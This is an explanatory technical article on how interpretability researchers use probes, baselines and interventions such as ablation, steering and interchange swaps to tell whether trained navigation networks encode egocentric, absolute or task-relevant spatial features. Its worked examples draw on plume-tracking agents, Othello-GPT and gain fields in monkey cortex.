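# Whether trained perception and navigation networks encode task-relevant or absolute spatial features

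## Absolute, egocentric and task-relevant features

A neural network that navigates a building, plays a video game or moves a robot arm turns information about where things are into actions. It learns how to represent space during training, and nobody chooses the representation by hand. The network may learn positions and compass directions in coordinates fixed to the world, or it may learn quantities that bear directly on the next action, such as how far to the left a target lies. Interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute internally, has tools for telling these outcomes apart.

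Flying insects searching for the source of an odour surge upwind while they smell it and cast from side to side across the wind when they lose it. In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), Singh, van Breugel and colleagues trained simulated agents that came to fly in much the same way. At each time step, an agent's network receives the local odour concentration and two components of the wind velocity relative to the agent's heading. It outputs a turn and a forward speed. The trained mapping from observations, and often memory, to actions is called the agent's *policy*.

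To turn an agent into the wind, a policy can use either the compass directions of both the wind and the agent's heading, or only the angle between them.

### Frames of reference

A *reference frame* is the origin and axes used to measure a position or direction. *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation* (Wolbers and Wiener, 2014) gives the usual definitions from neuroscience. An egocentric frame has its origin at the observer, and its axes turn with the observer's heading. An allocentric frame lies outside the observer and stays the same wherever the observer stands or looks.

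In a network, an *absolute* (or allocentric) feature tracks a quantity in a frame fixed to the world or the screen. An *egocentric* feature tracks a quantity relative to the agent's position and heading. A *task-relevant* feature tracks a quantity that the best action depends on, in any frame.

For the wind, the conversion between frames is a subtraction:

egocentric wind angle = wind direction − heading

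Both angles on the right-hand side are measured counter-clockwise from the x axis, so a wind of 0° blows along that axis from left to right. If the agent heads up the y axis (90°) in that wind, the egocentric angle is −90°. The air crosses its body from left to right, and it must turn 90° left to face the wind. If the wind rotates to 90° and the agent to 180°, the egocentric angle is still −90° and the agent must still turn 90° left.

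Positions need a subtraction and then a rotation. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, write an object's position in an agent's frame as

R(−φ) · (p_object − p_agent)

where the two p's are world coordinates, φ is the agent's heading and R(−φ) is the rotation that undoes it. Put an agent at (2,3), facing up the y axis, with a goal at (5,7). The subtraction gives (3,4), and the rotation turns this into 4 ahead and 3 to the right. Now shift the whole scene by (10,0). The agent is at (12,3), the goal is at (15,7), the difference is still (3,4), and neither egocentric number changes. A policy that takes in only those two numbers must respond identically in both places. A policy that takes in world coordinates has to learn that the two situations are equivalent, and game-playing agents of this kind lost about half their score when Derstroff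 and colleagues shifted the scene.

If the agent stays at (2,3) and turns to face along the x axis, the goal is 3 units ahead and 4 to the left. It is still 5 units away, because turning changes egocentric directions but not egocentric distances. Walking generally changes both. The goal's world coordinates stay at (5,7) throughout.

A world-fixed frame needs axes, and it can be unclear where they come from. Wolbers and Wiener use the example of a visitor to St Peter's Square in Rome, which is oval and has no obvious direction to call north. A simulator has axes because a programmer put them there, but the network inside it may never receive them. Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, suggests that even apparently allocentric codes in the brain may all derive from egocentric ones. For example, a window that is left of the door from the street is right of it from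 inside the house. This example applies less to a network whose training world came with axes, because a coordinate such as x = 5 doesn't depend on a viewer as "left" does.

Filimon also draws on the psychologist Roberta Klatzky's distinction between quantities that are primitives of a representation and those that must be derived from it in one or more steps. This distinction is important for networks. For example, any two of wind direction, heading and egocentric wind angle determine the third, so a network that contains two of them also contains the third, at least implicitly.

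### What the best action depends on

A feature can be both absolute and task-relevant, because "absolute" describes its frame of reference and "task-relevant" describes its use. Jong and Stone (2005) use the Taxi problem as a test case in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. A taxi moves north, south, east or west on a five-by-five grid with walls to fetch a passenger from one of four marked squares. The best move depends on the taxi's absolute position on the grid, and the actions themselves are compass directions.

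Relative features can also be nearly useless for a task. Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag, in which an agent must catch a moving target in a bounded arena while five other moving objects act as distractors. They trained the same type of network several times, each time describing the scene relative to a different object, the anchor. With the agent itself as anchor, the agent made 22.4 catches in 500 steps. With the target as anchor it made 20.7, even though that frame is not egocentric. It made 0.7 catches with a distractor as anchor, 1.4 with a fixed landmark, and 1.8 with absolute coordinates.

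The most informative result is that positions relative to a fixed landmark did not help the network. They differ from absolute positions only by a constant and, like agent-centred positions, do not change when the whole scene shifts. A network could in principle take absolute coordinates and subtract the agent's position internally, but this one still played very badly after 3 million training steps. Because the experiment varied the inputs, it is evidence about which quantities make a task easy to learn, not about what a successful network computes from inputs that lack them.

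A flying agent's own motion also creates wind. Van Breugel, Jewell and Houle (2022), in *Active anemosensing hypothesis*, define the *apparent wind*, which a flying insect's antennae sense, as the vector sum of the ambient wind and this motion-induced wind. Suppose the air moves along the x axis at 0.5 metres per second and the agent moves up the y axis at the same speed. The ambient wind comes from 90° to the agent's left, but the agent feels wind from 45° to its left. In still air it feels a headwind whichever way it flies. The ambient wind, measured relative to the ground, may therefore be the quantity that points towards the source, but no sensor on a flying body measures it directly.

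An insect can still work it out. Van Breugel and colleagues start from three angles that flies are known to encode: the heading φ, the direction of airspeed relative to the head γ, and the direction of travel relative to the head ψ. If ζ is the ambient wind direction and v the ratio of ground speed to wind speed, then

v · sin(γ − ψ) = sin(γ + φ − ζ)

This is one equation with two unknowns, v and ζ. If the insect changes course, the way the angles change over time gives a second equation. In simulations, the estimates were best for paths with frequent, large turns, which may be part of why plume-tracking insects zigzag.

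An insect can also get upwind without estimating wind direction, by turning until the apparent wind lines up with its direction of travel. Mathematically, upwind flight is the only stable outcome of this rule. An observer who saw only the flight path could easily conclude, wrongly, that the insect had an internal estimate of wind direction. Van Breugel and colleagues doubt that real flies depend on the rule. In 700 wind-tunnel flights, the size of a turn correlated with its peak speed, which suggests that the fly had set its new heading before it began to turn.

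### The case for keeping only what the action needs

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error, gives a theoretical reason to expect task-relevant codes. A policy can treat two situations as one whenever they call for the same action. A rule that groups detailed states in this way is a *state abstraction*. Li, Walsh and Littman sorted such rules into five types in 2006, according to what each preserves, and Walsh, Li and Littman restate the scheme in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The types range from a rule that preserves a full one-step model of the world (where each action leads and what reward it brings) to one that preserves only the optimal action.

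Jong and Stone call the condition behind this last rule *policy irrelevance*. A variable is policy-irrelevant in a given state s if some single action is optimal whatever value the variable takes:

there is an action a such that Q\*(s′, a) ≥ Q\*(s′, a′) for every state s′ and every action a′

where s′ runs over the states that match s on all the other variables, and Q\* is the reward an agent can expect if it takes an action and plays optimally from then on. In the Taxi problem the passenger's destination is policy-irrelevant while the passenger is still waiting, because the taxi has to drive to the pickup square first in any case. Once the passenger is aboard, the destination matters almost everywhere on the grid.

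At a resolution of one degree, there are 129,600 combinations of wind direction and heading. If the agent only has to face upwind, it needs only the egocentric angle, which is the wind direction relative to its heading and has 360 possible values. Once a network has computed this angle, it no longer needs the absolute wind direction or the heading.

Jong and Stone themselves point out a gap in the argument, which is that the distinctions needed to express the best policy may not be enough to learn it. In their toy example, the action with the higher immediate reward leads to a state of lower value, and the merged description combines that state with a better one. A learner with only the merged description therefore picks the wrong action. Walsh and colleagues show more generally that both planning and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can go wrong under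 the rule that preserves only the optimal action. Methods that search directly for a good policy may still succeed.

Many trained agents fall somewhere in between. For example, the networks of Singh and colleagues have one output that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward during training, and both read from the same recurrent layer. Future reward depends on factors such as the distance still to fly, so training can encourage that layer to encode more information than the agent needs to choose its next turn.

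Exact merging is also rarely possible outside small grids. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) observe that it achieves nothing where no two situations are exactly alike, so they study approximate merging instead. The theory also covers only what a policy *may* discard. Unless training penalises unneeded information, a network can encode absolute position and never use it.

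### The case for a map

An agent with many goals has a reason to prefer fixed coordinates. Wolbers and Wiener argue that with purely egocentric memory, it would have to update the distance and direction of every possible goal each time it moved. With a map, it updates only its own position and heading, and computes the way to a goal when needed. The two schemes take about the same amount of computation for one goal, but the map takes much less for a hundred, and adding a goal requires only one new entry. Wolbers and Wiener doubt, however, that people hold a whole city in one frame, and think linked local maps are more likely.

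Fixed directions also help with short-term memory. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026), fruit flies walked on a ball through a virtual corridor of vinegar odour. They followed one edge of the corridor, repeatedly stepping out into clean air and coming back, rather than simply surging upwind inside it. When the experimenters removed a slanted corridor while a fly was outside, the fly kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to the edge, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres. Unlike an egocentric record of that direction, a compass direction would stay correct each time the fly turned.

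Fly brains use both absolute and egocentric codes, one after the other. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, recorded one group of neurons that tracks the fly's compass heading and another that tracks the compass direction it is trying to hold. When they rotated the virtual scene by 90°, the heading signal rotated with it and the goal signal stayed where it was. A third group of neurons compares the two signals and outputs a command to turn left or right. If a trained network works in a similar way, it uses different reference frames at different layers.

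Some training environments also blur the distinction. In *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind*, Piro, Carbone and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that has no world coordinates. It moves upwind, downwind or crosswind relative to a running estimate of the local wind, and in a mild, turbulent wind it found the source in about nine trials out of ten. They note that in a strong, steady wind the estimate settles on one direction, so the wind-relative frame is effectively fixed. Data collected only in that wind could not be used to distinguish a wind-relative code from an absolute one.

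### Reading and editing activations

Researchers look at a network's *activations* to find out which code it has. An activation is the vector of numbers a layer produces for one input. For example, a layer of 64 units, the size Singh and colleagues used, produces 64 numbers at every time step.

A *probe* is a small, often linear model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. They might record a plume tracker's activations over many flights, then fit one probe to the compass direction of the wind and another to its egocentric angle. A good fit shows that the quantity can be recovered from the layer, but doesn't show that the policy uses it.

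A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large set of directions in activation space and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature. The researcher does not have to name a quantity in advance, but then has to find out what, if anything, each direction tracks.

In an *intervention*, researchers change an activation while the network runs and measure the effect on the output. Only interventions directly test whether a code influences behaviour. *Ablation* removes a unit, feature or direction. *Steering* adds to a feature or clamps it at a set value. An *interchange intervention* replaces an activation with the one the network produced on another chosen input.

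Neuroscientists use methods similar to the first two on living brains. Currier, Matheson and Nagel (2020), in *Encoding and control of orientation to airflow*, silenced a group of fly neurons that respond to the direction of airflow, and the flies no longer chose the right corrective turns when the airflow changed. Mussells Pires and colleagues did the equivalent of steering by using a laser to activate goal-direction neurons at one of two sites. The anatomy suggested that these sites corresponded to goals about 180° apart, and the flies settled on headings that differed by 166° on average.

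## How probes tell one reference frame from another

A linear probe can add, subtract and rescale anything a layer contains, which is enough to turn some absolute codes into relative ones. So even if a probe predicts the goal's position relative to the agent almost perfectly, the network itself may not represent that relative position.

### Displacements need only subtraction

Let a be the activation vector, and suppose that a layer carries the positions of the agent and the goal linearly, both in world coordinates:

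p_agent = A·a + b

p_goal = G·a + c

where A and G are matrices and b and c are constants. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

p_goal − p_agent = (G − A)·a + (c − b)

The right-hand side is also a matrix times the activations plus a constant, so it is a linear probe. A probe trained on displacements will learn G − A even if the network never subtracts one position from the other.

If a layer encodes the agent's position and the displacement to the goal, a linear probe can also add them to get the goal's world position. More generally, if linear probes can decode any two of these three quantities, one can also decode the third to some extent.

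The precision of the probes can help distinguish the reference frames. If two position probes are each off by about 1 metre, and their errors are unrelated, subtracting one position from the other gives a displacement that is off by about 1.4 metres. A displacement probe accurate to 10 centimetres would mean the layer encodes the displacement more precisely than either position.

The same ambiguity affects work on language models. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table" and trained linear probes to recover the spatial relation. The probes were nearly perfectly accurate. The model might encode the relation itself, or it might encode a position for each object, and the probe then compares the positions. The model might also just carry forward the word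 "above" from the prompt.

### Body coordinates need multiplication

The displacement (Δx, Δy) still has world axes. Written out, its rotation into the axes of an agent with heading φ is

ahead = cos φ · Δx + sin φ · Δy

left = cos φ · Δy − sin φ · Δx

Every term multiplies a function of the heading by a displacement, and a linear probe cannot multiply one part of an activation by another. Suppose a layer carries only cos φ, sin φ, Δx and Δy, each along its own direction. If headings cover the full circle evenly, and displacements are spread evenly in all directions at every heading, the best linear prediction of "ahead" is a constant, so the probe's R² (the share of the variance it accounts for) is zero. If a linear probe does recover "ahead" and "left", the network or its inputs must already have combined heading with displacement, which makes this result stronger evidence than recovering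 displacement alone.

The evidence is weaker when headings vary little. If they are spread evenly within 30° of the x axis, cos φ stays close to 1 and Δx is a good substitute for "ahead". A linear probe for "ahead" on the layer just described then reaches an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.41 when headings range up to 90° either side. The researcher can detect the substitution by testing the probe on new headings. If they train it on the narrow range and then turn all the headings by 90°, its R² falls from 0.91 to −0.91, much worse than always guessing the average.

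Wind angles also need multiplication, although "wind direction − heading" looks like a simple subtraction. Because 359° and 1° are neighbours, researchers usually have a probe predict the sine and cosine of an angle, and

sin(wind − heading) = sin(wind) · cos(heading) − cos(wind) · sin(heading)

A layer that carries the sines and cosines of the two absolute directions separately does not, in general, make the egocentric angle linearly readable.

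"Readable" therefore needs a definition that mentions the probe. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot policies, supplies one. Choose a class V of readouts, a distance d between a predicted and a true value, and an error tolerance ε. A quantity z is readable from the activations a if

inf over γ in V of E[ d(γ(a), z) ] ≤ ε

Here γ is a single readout, E is the average over situations, and "inf" is the lowest average error that readouts in the class can reach or approach. If V contains only linear maps plus a constant, z is *linearly readable*. For angles, d should be the shorter distance around the circle, so that 179° and −179° are 2° apart.

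The result depends on the choice of V. If V contains every possible function, any quantity that the network's input determines can be read from a layer that preserves the input, so being able to read it is no evidence of what the network has computed. The average also depends on the data, so a quantity can be readable in one set of recordings and not in another.

### Heading or wind angle?

Some data cannot separate two frames, whatever the probe. Heading and egocentric wind angle are an example:

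| Wind direction | Heading | Egocentric wind angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | −90° |
| 0° | 150° | −150° |
| 45° | 150° | −105° |
| 45° | 195° | −150° |

While the wind stays at 0°, the egocentric wind angle is always the heading with its sign reversed, so a probe for one also decodes the other, with the same score. A unit that is most active at a heading of 150° could be tuned to that heading or to an egocentric wind angle of −150°, and more recordings in the same wind will not show which.

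When the wind changes to 45°, a heading unit is still most active at 150°. A unit tuned to a wind angle of −150° is now most active at a heading of 195°, because 45 − 195 = −150. If the researcher plots activity against heading, the wind-angle unit's curve moves by 45°, while the heading unit's curve doesn't move. A curve that moves by 20° fits neither description and suggests that the unit responds to a mixture of heading and wind angle.

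Positions have the same problem. If the goal never moves, the displacement to it is a constant minus the agent's position, so any linear probe for one also gives the other. In both cases, varying the quantities independently fixes the problem. Varying the wind between flights may not be enough, because a successful plume tracker spends much of its time facing upwind, so its heading still changes with the wind direction. The researcher may have to place the agent at headings it would not take on its own, or feed the network constructed inputs.

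Neuroscientists use the same kind of design. In *Position- and scale-invariant object-centered spatial localization in monkey frontoparietal cortex*, monkeys had to reach for a place defined relative to an object on a screen, and the object appeared at random in one of two positions. The same place on the object could therefore be at different places on the screen, so the researchers could test whether position on the object or position on the screen better explained each neuron's activity.

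Another test shifts or rotates the whole scene, including the agent, which changes world coordinates but not egocentric ones. This only works if the change affects the network's input. If the only input is a first-person camera, moving everything together produces identical images, so the activations stay the same whichever reference frame the network uses. In that case, the researcher has to move one thing relative to the others, such as the goal relative to the landmarks.

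### Units that serve several frames at once

Linear decoding of body-frame coordinates from a layer shows that the layer combines heading and displacement correctly, but not that it uses the body frame. Neuroscientists found the same limitation when they studied how the brain locates things it sees.

To a good approximation, the direction of a target relative to the head is its position on the retina plus the position of the eye. Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe recordings from area 7a of the monkey brain. Each cell responded to targets in one region of the retina. When the monkey looked elsewhere, that region stayed fixed on the retina, but the strength of the response changed. They modelled the firing rate as

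rate = G(eye position) × W(retinal position)

The factor G is the cell's *gain field*. A weak response from one such cell is ambiguous, because the target may be off-centre or the eyes may be turned the wrong way. Andersen and Zipser never found a cell tuned to a fixed place relative to the head at every eye position.

They then trained a network to report head-centred location. It had a 10-by-10 retinal array and four eye-position units as inputs, and one layer of hidden units. After about 1,000 training trials, its error was below 8°, the spacing of the retinal inputs. The hidden units now resembled the cells, with receptive fields fixed on the retina and responses scaled by eye position. The output units computed head-centred location from weighted sums of the hidden units' activity, although someone who inspected the hidden units one at a time would conclude that the layer used retinal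 coordinates.

Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, explained why this works. They built 121 model units, one for each combination of 11 retinal positions and 11 eye positions. Each unit multiplies a bell-shaped function of retinal position by an S-shaped function of eye position. One weighted sum of these units gave a bell-shaped response centred on a retinal position, and another gave one centred on a head-centred position, both to within 3% on average. Such units are *basis functions*, meaning that weighted sums of them can approximate many other functions. Both frames, and many others, can therefore be read linearly from the same units.

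Multiplying the retinal and eye-position signals is essential for a linear readout of head-centred position. A head-centred response that peaks when retinal position r and eye position e add up to zero, with the 18° width that Pouget and Sejnowski used, equals 1 at (r, e) = (0°, 0°) and (30°, −30°), and about 0.25 at (30°, 0°) and (0°, −30°). Both pairs of points contain the same values of r and e, so any function of r plus any function of e has the same total over each pair. The head-centred response totals 2 over the first pair and about 0.5 over the second. No linear readout can therefore produce it from one population that encodes only retinal position and another that encodes only eye position.

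The question of which frame a layer like this uses may have no answer, so it is more useful to ask which quantity the next layer reads out. In Pouget and Sejnowski's model, each output extracts only the coordinates needed for the behaviour it controls. This flexibility requires many units, because they must cover every combination of inputs. Adding head position at 11 levels would raise the count from 121 to 1,331.

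Researchers later found gain fields well beyond the parietal cortex. *Perisaccadic Updating of Visual Representations and Attentional States* lists reports from early visual areas, premotor cortex and the superior colliculus in monkeys, and from human brain imaging. Filimon describes a later basis-function network, by Deneve and Pouget, that produces movements directed at an object without forming an object-centred representation. A network can therefore behave according to a reference frame even if none of its units is tuned in that frame.

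### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a probe in the wrong frame in artificial networks involves Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without giving it the rules or any view of the board. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes worked well but linear probes worked poorly, which suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

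Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They classified each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then read the board almost perfectly:

| Probe and labels | Accuracy at the first layer probed | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
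| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The reason is again that a linear probe cannot multiply two features. Let c be the colour of a square, with +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, and let t be the turn, with +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The player-relative label is m = c·t, and because t² = 1, the colour is c = m·t. Even if a layer encodes both m and t linearly, a linear probe cannot combine them to get c. If the data contained only positions with black to move, t would always be +1, the two sets of labels would be identical and both probes would succeed, just as heading and wind angle are indistinguishable in a constant wind.

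This code describes colour by ownership, relative to the player, but it describes position absolutely, using the fixed squares of the board.

Other evidence supports the mine/yours description. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. When they added the probe's directions to the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors compared with the legal moves on the edited board, down from 2.72 without the edit. But the network probably does not rely only on the board code to find legal moves, because late in the game the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did.

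*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear mine/yours probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the investigation to seven other types of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

A large gap between linear and nonlinear probes is thus a reason to try other frames before concluding that a code is nonlinear.

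### Comparing probes in rival frames

The Othello comparison was easy to interpret because the two linear probes had the same form, used activations from the same layers and had three output labels each. Probes for different spatial frames are often less closely matched.

Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to travel between places in London, Paris and New York using street-level photographs. One recurrent network received the images and the goal, specified by its distances to fixed landmarks. A second network chose the actions. The researchers hoped that the first would convert the absolute goal into a relative direction for the second. To test this, they trained small nonlinear decoders on the first network's 256 units. Along three sample routes, the decoded map positions of the agent and the goal were noisy but recognisable.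 A decoder for the egocentric direction of the goal had an average error of about 60°, compared with 90° for random guessing.

The absolute frame's apparent advantage may reflect the agent's input and training. The goal's absolute position was already in the input, and the standard version of the agent was also trained to predict its compass heading from the same units. A nonlinear decoder with access to agent position, goal position and heading can compute the egocentric direction itself, so even the modest success at 60° need not mean that the network had computed it. A relative code could also have been clearer further on, because the decoders did not read the compressed version of the 256 units that the second network received.

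The scores are hard to compare, since one type of decoder chose among map squares 100 metres wide and the other among 16 directions. Displacement errors can be compared in metres, because rotation preserves length, so a miss of 2 metres in world axes is also a miss of 2 metres in body axes. R² can differ between the two frames even when the error is the same, because it depends on how much each coordinate varies, and an agent that usually faces its goal has little left-right variation. A typical error of 2 metres gives an R² of 0.75 if left-right offsets have a standard deviation of 4 metres, but 0.96 for a world coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 metres.

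### Untrained networks, control tasks and floors

A probe can also succeed because the information was already in the input. Random layers preserve much of what enters them, and researchers have decoded spatial information even from object-recognition networks with random weights. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a standard baseline. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that nonlinear black/white probes for Othello-GPT had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on a randomly initialised one. The nonlinear probes were thus about 74% accurate on the untrained network, nearly as accurate as the linear black/white probe was on the trained one.

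Baselines can also be too weak. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe on an untrained network, and it scored between 34% and 37%. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game scores 61.8%, so it is the stronger baseline.

A *control task* checks how much the probe learns by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word type a fixed random label and trained the probe to predict it. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy. A spatial version could give each square of a map a fixed random "goal direction". A probe that learned these directions as well as the real ones might only have memorized an answer for each place.

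*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unnatural, because their labels are random and the best model simply memorises them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's contribution.

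A more targeted control shuffles the real labels within groups that share a suspected confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from a language model's hidden states, and the success rate varies with a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The probes trained on unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases.

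The equivalent control for a plume tracker shuffles egocentric wind angles among time steps with the same heading. In a constant wind, all those steps have the same angle, so the shuffle changes nothing and selectivity is correctly zero. In a varying wind, higher accuracy on the real angles than on the shuffled ones shows that the probe uses more than heading. A second shuffle, among steps with the same wind direction, tests whether the probe uses more than wind direction.

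Consecutive moments in a flight are very similar, and shuffling individual time steps would destroy that continuity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control that preserves it by swapping whole sequences of labels between runs. On one task with two equally likely answers, the control probes were about 50% accurate and the real probes at least 99.97%.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is then

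(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A natural floor for a probe of the egocentric wind angle is the score of the best prediction from heading alone. In a constant wind, heading predicts the angle perfectly, so the floor equals the ceiling and no probe score can show that the network encodes more than heading.

Garg applied the method to Othello-GPT. A floor that labels each disc by who placed it, ignoring flips, reached 80% accuracy on black/white labels. The linear probe reached only 74%, so its score isn't evidence that the network tracks flips. On mine/yours labels, the linear probe reached 99%, compared with 81% for the floor.

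Garg also re-examined the claim that Llama 2 models represent the absolute coordinates of named places. Short letter sequences in the names predicted world coordinates with an R² of 0.61. For places in the world and in the United States, the published probes still closed 63% to 77% of the gap between the letter-sequence baseline and a perfect score. For New York City, the baseline was 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they provide no good evidence that the model represents a map of the city.

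Researchers who test a probe in changed conditions need to compare its score with the ceiling, the highest score the data allow. Garg trained networks to pool the results of several simulated studies, then changed the data so that they revealed less about a hidden variable. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered a slightly larger share of the available range (82%, up from 78%). The drop in R² therefore does not by itself show that the representation was damaged. Similarly, a position probe may score worse in a rotated scene just because fewer landmarks are in view.

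## How a spatial feature's effect on behaviour is tested

A probe cannot show whether a policy uses a spatial feature it encodes, so researchers test this with interventions, whose effects they can measure in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, they edit the activation at one recorded moment and look at the next action. In a *closed-loop* test, the edited policy controls the agent, so each action affects what the agent senses next. The two tests can give different results. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a robot policy that received no information about the state of the robot's arm. It matched recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full policy, which had that information, but often failed when it controlled the robot. When the researchers restarted its failed attempts just before or during the grasp, the full policy rescued over 90% of them, while the policy without arm information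 rescued only 5.6%. Feedback can also hide an edit's effect, because an agent pushed off course at one step may correct itself at the next.

### Ablation and erasure

Researchers usually ablate a unit or feature by setting it to zero or to its average value. If a plume tracker then stops turning upwind, its turns depended on something in that unit, but the test does not show what the unit encodes. It might be the wind, or whether the agent smells any odour.

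A value of zero can itself carry spatial information. If a unit encodes an x coordinate measured from the centre of an arena, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network the value for the centre. The edited agent might then turn too far left in some places and too far right in others, and these errors could average to zero. Researchers therefore need to compare the edited and unedited runs situation by situation.

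Testing sparse autoencoder features requires a further precaution, because an autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a language model twice on the autoencoder's reconstruction, with and without a feature. Using the original activation as the baseline would have counted the reconstruction error as part of the feature's effect. They found that removing the same feature in different contexts rarely changed the output in one consistent direction.

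*Erasure* removes only what a probe reads. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation, the edit is

h ← h − (h · v) v

Removing an angle requires erasing two directions, one for its sine and one for its cosine. The usual control is to erase random directions instead. This comparison can be unfair because activations may have only a small component along a random direction, so erasing it changes them less. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also rescaled the random edits until they changed the activation as much as the real edit did.

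Another control is to test a behaviour that should not depend on the erased quantity. If a robot arm can no longer reach the right place, for example, researchers might check whether its gripper still closes on command.

### Steering by 30°

Steering allows a more precise prediction. Suppose a policy turns to face the wind, which it does when the egocentric wind angle is 180°. Counting left turns as positive, the required turn is

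turn = egocentric wind angle + 180°

If researchers add 30° to the network's egocentric wind code, the agent should turn 30° further to the left. This should happen at any place and any compass heading, because neither appears in the formula.

Now suppose that the edited directions really encode the agent's absolute heading. The same turn, written in absolute angles, is

turn = wind direction − heading + 180°

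Heading is subtracted in the formula for the turn, so adding 30° to it should move the turn 30° to the right. The network computes the turn as if the agent faced 30° further left than it does.

| Wind direction | Heading | Turn without an edit | +30° in an egocentric wind code | +30° in a heading code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | none | 30° left | 30° right |
| 0° | 90° | 90° left | 120° left | 60° left |
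| 45° | 195° | 30° left | 60° left | none |

The edit changes the turn by 30° in every row under both hypotheses. Only the sign of the change differs, so researchers need to report it to tell the two codes apart. If they leave the edit in place during a closed-loop run, the first agent should settle on a course 30° to the left of upwind and the second 30° to the right.

An agent moves in the direction of an edit that changes where it should go, but in the opposite direction if the edit changes where it already seems to be. Moving in the opposite direction is called *compensation*, and it also matters when researchers edit the wrist angle in a robot policy.

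Clamping the wind code at a fixed value distinguishes an egocentric code from an absolute one. Adding 30° does not, because both egocentric and absolute wind direction have a plus sign in the formula. With an egocentric code held at 30°, the formula gives a turn of 210° to the left, which is the same as 150° to the right, in every situation, so the agent would keep turning. With an absolute code held at 30°, the agent would turn 30° left from a heading of 180° and 120° left from a heading of 90°, and would stop turning at a heading of 210°.

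These predictions apply only while the agent is trying to fly upwind. If the policy limits how far the agent can turn in one step, the researchers have to add up its turns over several steps. Useful controls are an edit of −30°, which should reverse the response, and edits of equal size along random directions, which should produce no consistent turn.

Measuring task success as well as movement is useful. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), constant steering raised a robot arm's path as intended, but the robot did not complete its task reliably.

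### Interchange interventions

With steering, the researcher has to choose the value and size of the edit, whereas an interchange intervention takes the value from another run. If P is the projection onto the directions of the supposed code, then

h_new = h_target − P h_target + P h_source

The source run supplies the part of the activation that lies along those directions, and the target run supplies the rest.

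A single well-chosen swap can distinguish three codes. For example, the target run could have a wind direction of 0° and a heading of 90°, so the agent would normally turn 90° left. The source run could have a wind direction of 45° and a heading of 195°. If the swapped part encodes the egocentric wind angle, the agent should turn 30° left, as it would in the source run. If it encodes the absolute wind direction, the agent should turn 135° left. If it encodes the heading, the agent should turn 15° right.

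A swap that should change nothing is also informative. If the wind and the agent are both rotated by 90° in the source run, the wind's direction relative to the agent stays the same, so swapping in an egocentric code from that run should leave the turn at 90° left.

In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), researchers used such swaps on robot policies. They instructed a robot to pick up one object and inserted activations from a run aimed at a second. The robot's planned movement then switched to the second object.

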